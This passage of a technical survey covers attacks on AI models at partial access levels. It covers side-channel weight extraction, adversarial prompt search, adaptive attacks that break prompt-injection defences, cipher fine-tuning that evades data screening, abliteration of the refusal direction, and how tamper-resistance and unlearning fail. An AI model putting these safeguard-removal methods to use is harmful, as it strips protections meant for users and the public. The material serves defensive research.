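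An attacker who only wants a working copy has an easier task. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the eight-layer network was as accurate as the original, even though many of its weights were slightly wrong. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 traces. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000. The number of traces needed appeared to grow exponentially with depth, while the number of weights had little effect. An attacker can still use a partial copy by keeping the recovered early layers and training the rest, which takes less data than training a new model.

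Realistic noise made the attack much less accurate. The researchers matched the noise in their simulation to the results of Horvath and colleagues in *BarraCUDA*, who had used random weights and assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier ones. Under those conditions, the attack used about 12 million traces to recover exactly 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. With a trained network and no knowledge of earlier weights, it recovered only 34% and 2%. The experiments on physical devices therefore show that weights leak from real chips, but not that anyone can copy a large model this way, since leading language models have far more layers than any of these targets.

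Chip designers can also make the measurements less informative. Masking combines each value with a fresh random number before the chip processes it, so the power use no longer follows the real value. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications from run to run. Both slow the computation and take up space on the chip. When told of the BarraCUDA attack, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is more useful for a guarded data centre than for a camera or drone that the attacker has bought.

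### When the user's data leaks

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) separates these hardware side channels from software ones, which an attacker observes without measuring the chip. Network traffic can leak information to someone who never touches the machine. Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of each packet.

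In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to infer a conversation's topic from these patterns and tested them on 28 popular language models. They assumed that only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic, such as money laundering. For many of the models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. Adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it.

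The eavesdropper learns nothing about the weights. The victim is the user, and the attacker may never have sent the model a query.

Physical side channels can also expose users' inputs. Batina and colleagues reversed their attack to recover a secret input to a network with known weights. A single trace was enough, because a network multiplies each input value by many weights in one run. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover inputs, which on such devices may include medical images or biometric data. Publishing a model's weights makes these attacks easier, because the attacker then knows one factor in each multiplication.

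### Starting from a public base model

Most developers can't afford to train a large model from scratch, and many instead fine-tune one that another company has published. An attacker who identifies the base model knows the target's architecture and has a close approximation of its weights before taking any measurements.

This helps most when the developer used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction:

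W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. As Horvath and colleagues in *Kraken* point out, the attacker needs to extract only these.

The base model also makes the remaining weights easier to recover. An attacker without it has to calculate each layer's inputs from weights recovered earlier, so any mistakes in those weights carry forward. Having the base model makes much of that calculation exact from the start. If the developer fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, most probably changed only a little, so the attacker can concentrate on values close to the originals. But rounding makes those values the hardest to tell apart. The attacker also needs to recover the weights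 more accurately, because a rough copy of the target may be no better than the public model.

Horvath and colleagues tried to read a language model's weights from a distance. They placed an antenna one metre from a consumer graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Knowing the range of the weights in the model's first layer reduced the possible values for a 16-bit weight from 65,536 to 5,106. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first among the candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They did not try to recover a complete LoRA correction, and they describe the long-distance attack as a proof of concept with little practical use so far.

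### Probabilities, losses and hosted fine-tuning

Some partial access comes from features that providers offer on purpose. Log probabilities were enough to recover the last layer of production language models, as the previous section described. A fine-tuning service that reports the training loss reveals similar information. For a language model, the loss on an example is usually the average of −log p over the tokens of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The loss would be 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 4.6 if every token had a probability of one in a hundred. The customer can therefore use the first loss reported for an example, before training has changed the weights, to work out how probable a chosen text is, even one that the model would almost never write, but still doesn't get the gradient.

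Fine-tuning gives the customer some control over the weights, through the examples and settings such as the number of passes over the data. It can improve a model's performance substantially. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, achieved the best score at the time on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems.

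Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, because training on new examples can make refusals less likely. Providers therefore run classifiers on the uploaded data and reject datasets with too much harmful content. Researchers have found ways around this screening. In a cipher attack, the customer writes the harmful material in code so that the classifier doesn't flag it, and trains the model to use the same code. A filter on the model's answers may also miss harmful content, because the answers are encoded.

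*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) identifies a more general weakness in defences that judge each example separately, because examples that look harmless individually can have a harmful effect together. The paper presents its attack as evidence of such defences' limits and describes other attacks as more practical.

Even so, a provider that offers fine-tuning keeps controls it would lose by publishing the model's weights. It can reject a dataset, limit the training settings or add examples that reinforce refusals. It can also test the new variant before the customer uses it, monitor later conversations and withdraw the variant if something goes wrong. A customer who gets past the screening can use the less restricted model only while the provider keeps running it, whereas someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights faces none of these checks and keeps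 the result.

### Whether gray-box is one category

These kinds of access don't form a scale, although the term "gray-box" suggests a midpoint on one. Someone with a probe may be able to read a few weights but not change them, while a fine-tuning customer can change weights but not read them, so neither has strictly more access than the other. The usual definition of gray-box access includes black-box access, so it doesn't cover the eavesdropper in *Whisper Leak*, who may be unable to query the model.

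A list of interfaces gives a developer more to work with:

| Interface | What the attacker needs | What it can expose or change | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use or radiation | The device, or equipment close to it | Architecture, some weights, users' inputs | Restrict physical access, mask or shuffle the computation |
| Encrypted traffic | A view of the network | Topics of users' conversations | Pad, batch or add packets |
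| Public base model | The name of the base | Architecture and approximate weights | Conceal which base it used |
| Log probabilities or losses | A customer account | Scores for chosen texts, sometimes the last layer | Round or withhold the numbers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customer account | The model's behaviour, including its refusals | Screen the data, test or withdraw the variant |

The term "gray-box" is too broad for analysing a device, so cryptographers specify what leaks, for instance the number of 1s in each stored value, and ask what an attacker could do with it. Anyone making a security claim about an AI model could similarly specify which interfaces it covers.

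A threat model would also have to cover combinations of partial access. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines queries that return only a label with electromagnetic measurements. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, the measurements show whether individual ReLUs are on or off, which an attacker who sees only labels needs a very large number of queries to work out. A service that looks safe because it returns only labels may be much less safe if the attacker can also get near the chip.

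## Finding adversarial inputs with and without the weights

Some attackers want to make a model misbehave rather than copy it, for instance by getting it to mislabel a picture or answer a request it should refuse. To do this, they search for an adversarial input. An attacker with the weights can work out which way to search, but how much that helps depends on whether the input is an image or text, and on how many queries the attacker could send without the weights.

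### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose a classifier f_θ gives an image x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image that solves

maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attacker keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the input to make the loss L large. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead. The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the usual limit for small colour images is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. With a language model, the attacker edits the text of a prompt, and the loss is low when the model is likely to comply.

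An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of L for every pixel value at once. The attacker moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. Each gradient takes one forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and one backward pass. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Risk Under Pressure* that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing the full gradient takes about as much as three forward passes.

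### One gradient or thousands of queries

A linear classifier shows what the attacker gains. Suppose it computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3x₄

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3) scores 0.3, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may change each number by at most 0.05.

The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5, −3). To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker decreases the inputs with positive weights and increases those with negative weights, each by the full 0.05. The new input, (0.55, 0.45, 0.75, 0.35), scores −0.025, and the answer becomes "dog". In general, the score falls by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which here is 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.325.

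An attacker who can only query the score has to estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to raise one input at a time by a small amount, such as 0.01, and divide the change in the score by that amount.

| Input raised by 0.01 | New score | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.320 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0.290 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0.305 | 0.5 |
| x₄ | 0.270 | −3 |

Both attackers found the same adversarial input, but the second needed one query for the starting score and four more for the slopes. With n inputs, measuring the slopes takes n queries beyond the first. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so measuring a single gradient would take about 150,000 queries. A neural network's gradient also changes as the input moves, so the attacker would have to measure it again at every step.

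Invisible changes can be enough because the formula adds up their effects across all the pixel values. If 150,528 weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every pixel value by 0.031 can move the score by about 47.

Query-only attackers soon found methods that needed fewer queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that an attacker with the weights often needs only a few gradient steps, while earlier query-only attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took hundreds of thousands of queries. Ilyas and colleagues reduced that number by using what an attacker can assume about a gradient in advance, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that the most efficient method then known succeeded 92.9% of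 the time with an average of 1,000 queries per image, far fewer than one per pixel value.

*Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. On several models it outperformed projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack described above. Anyone with the weights can run the same random search, so an attacker who has them should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The result means that the gradient attack was searching badly on those models, and that its failures were poor evidence of their security.

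*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum, since an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the whole function. It proves a lower bound on the number of queries a black-box attacker needs in order to do about as well as a white-box attacker. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, roughly how unpredictable the line between its labels is.

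### Why text is harder

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a token entirely, because no token lies one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 ways to fill ten positions.

Gradients can still help to rank the replacements. Inside the model, each token starts as a list with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 everywhere else. The attacker computes the gradient as if these entries could vary smoothly, which gives a slope g for every token in the vocabulary. Swapping token u for token v changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so

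change in loss ≈ g_v − g_u.

If the current token has a slope of −0.2 and two candidates have slopes of −1.5 and 0.4, the estimated changes are −1.3 and +0.6. An attacker who wants to make compliance more likely would test the first candidate.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between two tokens, which is often untrue, so the attacker runs the model on a selection of promising candidates and keeps the best. These checks take up most of the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, for large models, raising or lowering their estimate of the computation needed for the gradient by a third changed the total by only about 1%.

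In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, and these don't need the weights.

### The same model attacked with and without its weights

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each attack usually has its own budget of queries and helper models, as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out. Two recent studies avoid part of this problem by attacking the same models in several ways.

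Ehghaghi and colleagues counted all the arithmetic operations each attack used, including those of any helper model and the model that judged the answers. One of their targets was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. To succeed on half of the harmful requests, the gradient attack used an average of 400 trillion operations per request. A query-only attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's answers, used 39 trillion. Fixed templates that disguise the request used 23 trillion. After ten steps, the success rates were 73% with gradients, 97% with rewriting and 94% with templates.

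Gradient attacks usually take hundreds of steps, so ten is a short run. Someone who holds the weights can also run the rewriting attack on a private copy, where nobody counts the queries. The result is therefore evidence that an attacker could do very well without the weights, but not that having them is a handicap.

In one case the gradients clearly helped. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language. That training reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the gradient attack's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to gradient attacks producing strings of tokens unlike anything in the safety training.

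*SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark, compares 16 query-only attacks with 4 that need the weights, using 100 harmful requests and five open models.

| Model | Average of query-only attacks | Average of white-box attacks | Best query-only attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90% | 98% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71% | 81% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85% | 96% |
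| Phi-4-instruct | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97% | 78% |

The averages depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Some query-only attacks disguise a request so thoroughly that a small model no longer understands it. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when asked plainly, more than twice its average under those attacks. A real attacker would choose the best method available. The best white-box attack beat the best query-only attack by 1 to 11 percentage points on four models, but trailed it by 19 points on Qwen3-8B. The white-box attacks made about 59 recorded model calls per request, compared with 1 to 3.4 for groups of query-only attacks on the same models.

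### Borrowing another model's weights

An attacker without the target's weights can compute gradients on a surrogate model, such as a copy made by distillation or an open model that does similar work. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and does not query the target while making the adversarial input.

Adversarial images made with open models now often work on commercial ones. Some image encoders place pictures and captions in a common numerical space, with each picture close to its description. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs slightly until three open encoders of this kind placed each one near an unrelated target picture, then showed the altered photographs to ten commercial models. On average, 77.1% of them made a model describe something like the target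 picture. The rates were 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1.

An earlier method with the same three encoders averaged only 36.2%. It matched the pictures at each encoder's final layer, where a change can exploit quirks of that encoder. Nie and colleagues matched them at several late layers and favoured changes on which the encoders agreed. They had found that some of these layers represent images much as layers in other models do.

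The reported success rate depends on what counts as success. Nie and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions and counted any similarity score above 0.5 out of 1 as a success. M-Attack-V2, one of the older attacks they compared, reached 46.5% on GPT-5.4. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports only 5.5% for the same attack on the same model at a threshold of 0.8. The experiments were separate, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

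Nie and colleagues tested content moderation by asking models whether images contained violence or other unsafe content, so the results don't depend on similarity scores. Their changes to the images reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

Adversarial text has transferred less well. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradients from an open model with half a billion weights to attack one with 8 billion, they succeeded on 15% of requests. Success rose quickly and then levelled off, so more computation on the surrogate would not have helped much, though a larger surrogate might have. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which searches for prompts without gradients, reports that attacks developed on stronger open models often work on smaller ones, but many attacks found on weaker models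 failed on the largest open model. It also tests whether attacks found on an open model with 120 billion weights work unchanged on closed models.

A developer can keep its own weights secret and still face gradient attacks if someone else has published a similar enough model.

### Defences that had faced only weak attackers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Developers have published many defences against both, but often tested them only on fixed lists of known attacks.

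Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. For example, one defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Against this defence, attacks from a standard list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

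Gradients contributed little to finding adversarial inputs. Against a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a method that learned by trial and error from scores of the model's behaviour succeeded 98% of the time. On a subset of the tests, people attacking by hand collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

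Knowing how a defence worked could be more useful. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied it. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, developers should assume that attackers know how a defence works.

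Persistence also helps an attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a query-only attacker that kept adapting for 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have passed a 200-round test. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, but a stolen copy of the model would not include the filter.

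### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers working on image classifiers had learned a similar lesson seven years earlier, when many defences seemed to withstand attackers who had the weights. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference for 2018, all of which claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the team named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless for the standard attack but left the classifier just as easy to fool.

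Some defences shattered the gradient by adding a step with no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no bits at all, and the slope is zero. The attacker can get around this by running the real defence forwards but pretending, on the backward pass, that the awkward step is a smooth one. If a defence first processes the image with a function g that changes it very little, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can ignore g when computing the slope:

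∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. In its developers' tests, a model defended only by thermometer encoding was 50% accurate under attack. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient to reduce that accuracy to zero, with the same limit on changes to the image.

Other defences made the gradient random. One resized and padded each image differently every time, and its developers thought an attack covering many more of the possible resizings and paddings would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random versions of the image, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defences passed the image through so many successive computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. An attacker could recover a usable gradient by approximating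 or rewriting those computations. In all, six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training itself:

minimise over θ the average of max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and adjusts the weights to resist it. Athalye and colleagues tested two defences that use this method. They had the weights and working gradients but could not disprove the claims for either defence. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on small colour images when the changes were held to the usual size limit. This is far from secure, but the resistance comes from the function the model computes, so a better way of finding the gradient would not remove it.

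Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, as *Square Attack* did on some models. Other researchers then began to treat the list as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

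### Protection that depends on missing tools

Defences for models on phones have had a similar flaw. Many apps include a model in TensorFlow Lite, a format that can run a model but can't compute its gradients, so attackers convert the file to a format that can. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool designed to prevent this conversion. The tool gives each layer a meaningless name, moves the weights out of the model file and into the program that runs it, misstates the sizes of the layers, and adds fake layers and connections. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals and took only about 1% longer to run.

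The evidence for security was that existing tools stopped working. Three format converters, a program for reading model files and a method for finding similar models online had each succeeded on at least eight of the ten test models, but all five failed on every disguised model. Three standard gradient attacks also failed, because they needed a converted model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that someone could still reverse-engineer the program by hand with considerable effort, and that their method did not protect against attacks that use only queries.

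The program still had to use the correct weights whenever the model ran. A year later, a team with the same lead author built a tool that watches the program and copies the weights as they load. It recovered 98.76% of the weights on average from the same ten models, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *DynaMO*).

*DynaMO* proposes a stronger disguise that multiplies the weights in one layer by a secret number and divides those in a later layer by the same number. The program never holds the original weights, but the scaled network computes the same function and so has the same gradient with respect to its input. An attacker could search for adversarial inputs just as well with the scaled weights as with the originals.

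A cryptographic security claim covers every attacker within a stated budget, including those whose methods nobody has invented yet. The tests of *ModelObfuscator* covered five extraction tools and three gradient attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender can still benefit from making attacks take more resources, because real attackers have limited resources. That is reasonable if the defender measures the attack that takes the fewest, but once one person has built a new tool, an attack can become easy for everyone else. Nasr and colleagues distinguish "cryptographic-scale hardness" from a defence that takes a few days of GPU time to break. Of the three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, even the one that needed the most computation took fewer than 2^49 operations per request to succeed half the time, compared with up to 2^128 trial encryptions to find an AES key.

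## Removing safeguards by changing the weights

An attacker who uses adversarial inputs to get past a safeguard may need a new one for each request. Someone who can write to the weights can remove the safeguard itself, after which the model answers plainly worded requests. Developers have tried to prevent this by training models to resist tampering, by removing dangerous knowledge from them, and by filtering that knowledge out of the training data. Filtering has the best record so far, but a result from October 2026 casts doubt on part of that record.

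### A safeguard the attacker can edit

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights θ, so anyone who downloads the model can remove them with further training. The attacker minimises the same average loss L(f_θ(x), y) as the developer, over pairs of requests x and desired answers y, but replaces the developer's refusals with other answers. Training works equally well with either set of answers. An attacker with a copy of the weights also avoids the screening that hosted fine-tuning services apply.

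The analogy with ciphers is weak here. Editing a copy of AES would not help an attacker read someone else's message, because decrypting it would still require the key. A model that refuses a request often still contains the knowledge needed to answer it, so the attacker only has to change how the model responds.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that filters shipped alongside the weights are trivial to disable. They also point out that a developer cannot take back released weights. When outside testers found that responses from a 2025 update to GPT-4o were excessively flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

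### How little retraining it takes

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples and altering the model's internal numbers while it ran. The researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests, and ruled out any configuration that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%.

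For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak and averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so the jailbreak added little.

The 10% rule keeps the results realistic. Without it, the configuration that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also reduced its score on the general test from 59% to 18%, leaving it with too little knowledge to be much use even if it agreed to every request.

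Larger models were no harder to change. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples with LoRA, a method that needs less compute than full fine-tuning, raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. The version with 8 billion weights reached 0.83 with LoRA. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more compliant, so a company that adapts a model to its own work can weaken the safeguards by accident.

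Researchers often measure an attack by its number of steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

### Removing the refusal direction

An attacker can also change the weights without training the model further. A language model internally represents the text of a request as long lists of numbers. Researchers reported in 2024 that refusal in safety-trained models depends largely on a single direction in the space of these lists, meaning one fixed pattern of increases and decreases. Harmful requests tend to shift the numbers along this direction, and the model then refuses.

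In abliteration, an attacker estimates the refusal direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that this direction no longer affects part of the model. The attack requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. The aim is to remove only the model's tendency to refuse and leave its knowledge intact.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of harmful requests. The model complied with 5% to 13% of the requests before the attack, depending on the set, and 85% to 97% after it.

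### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known defence, tampering attack resistance (TAR), resembles the adversarial training that developers use for image classifiers, except that the simulated attack changes the weights instead of the input. At each stage of training, the developer runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage:

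minimise over θ the average over attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λ·R(θ).

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, H measures how harmful the attacked model is, R penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between H and R.

A more recent defence, SEAM, trains the model until the gradient for harmful tasks points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary tasks. Each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers should then make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

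In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, TAR modestly reduced the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also reduced the model's score on the general test by more than half, from about 0.45 to 0.18, before anyone had attacked the model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The researchers also built their own versions of seven defences, including TAR, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One defence, Booster, was tested on Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. The model's harmfulness score after this attack was 0.07 with Booster and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82, with or without careful tuning of Booster. Only a hosted fine-tuning service could impose limits like those of the weak attack.

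Kuo and colleagues tested whether TAR and SEAM could withstand an attack that did not use fine-tuning. They applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then used abliteration.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered before the attack | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

After abliteration, the success rates across all the defended models, including smaller ones, ranged from 16% to 96%. Most had been below 10% before, although the model with TAR already answered 29% of one set of requests. SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports both 33% and 77% for the same attack on the same requests.

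These rates overstate what a single attempt would achieve. The researchers tried 96 variants of the attack on the 8-billion-weight models and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful answer. Still, ten variants chosen using a separate set of requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This raised success rates by at most nine percentage points on the 8-billion-weight models. They propose that developers add abliteration to the attacks they simulate during training, which reduced success rates by 10% to 20%.

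Published claims about tamper resistance have often failed independent testing. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps. Part of the reason is that a defence can look strong under one attack setting and weak under another. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used several step sizes to attack a model protected by TAR. The model had learned almost nothing after 510 steps at the smallest step size, but the attack succeeded in about 66 steps at a larger one.

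### Making a model forget

Removing a model's refusals would be much less useful to an attacker if the model did not have the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model and leave the rest intact. Researchers often test it with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that experts wrote as a relatively harmless substitute for questions about biological weapons.

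In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, versions of Llama-3.1-8B treated with six unlearning methods scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would give 25%. The untreated model scored 48%. The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it reached 60%. With the best settings, this took about 20 to 50 steps for the unlearned models and 10 for the untreated one, so unlearning added at most about 40 steps to the attack.

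Such a fast recovery could mean either that the knowledge was still in the weights or that the model relearned it from the attacker's data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) provides evidence that it was still there. The researchers used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, and then fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back. The model could hardly have learned it from those articles, so circuit breaking must have hidden it without removing it.

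### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop their models from learning the material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first searched the documents for 6,178 technical terms connected with biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept many of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

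WMDP-Bio scores can overstate a model's knowledge of biology, because a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other language models could all answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the remaining 868 questions, and the strictly filtered model scored 35%.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods used for comparison. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not improve their scores on biological threats. One would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights, since an attacker would then have to supply it.

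Running 10,000 steps is still not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, whereas training one of the models took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect finding good training data to be harder. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and data on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. However, nobody knows how good the data has to be for an attack to work.

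An attacker can also give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tested. A model that can search the internet could find such passages itself, but so could a person with access to the same sources.

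Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another team, which had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that the models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question, and that these appear in only a small part of the training data, whereas it can be rude or compliant without learning anything specific. The evidence is mixed even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

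### Slowing down the attacker's training

None of these defences came with a proof. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues developed a defence that has one, under stated conditions, and then proved that an informed attacker can undo it.

Their defence relies on a limit on how fast gradient descent can go. Each training step subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the step size. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, a large step overshoots the lowest point and ends up higher on the other side. For the simple loss (c/2)·w², where c is the curvature, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc, so training diverges if η is larger than 2/c.

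The direction with the sharpest curvature therefore limits the step size for all the others. Suppose the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of one millionth is safe, but each step covers only a millionth of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so halving that distance takes about 693,000 steps. Updates can also become so small that the computer rounds them away.

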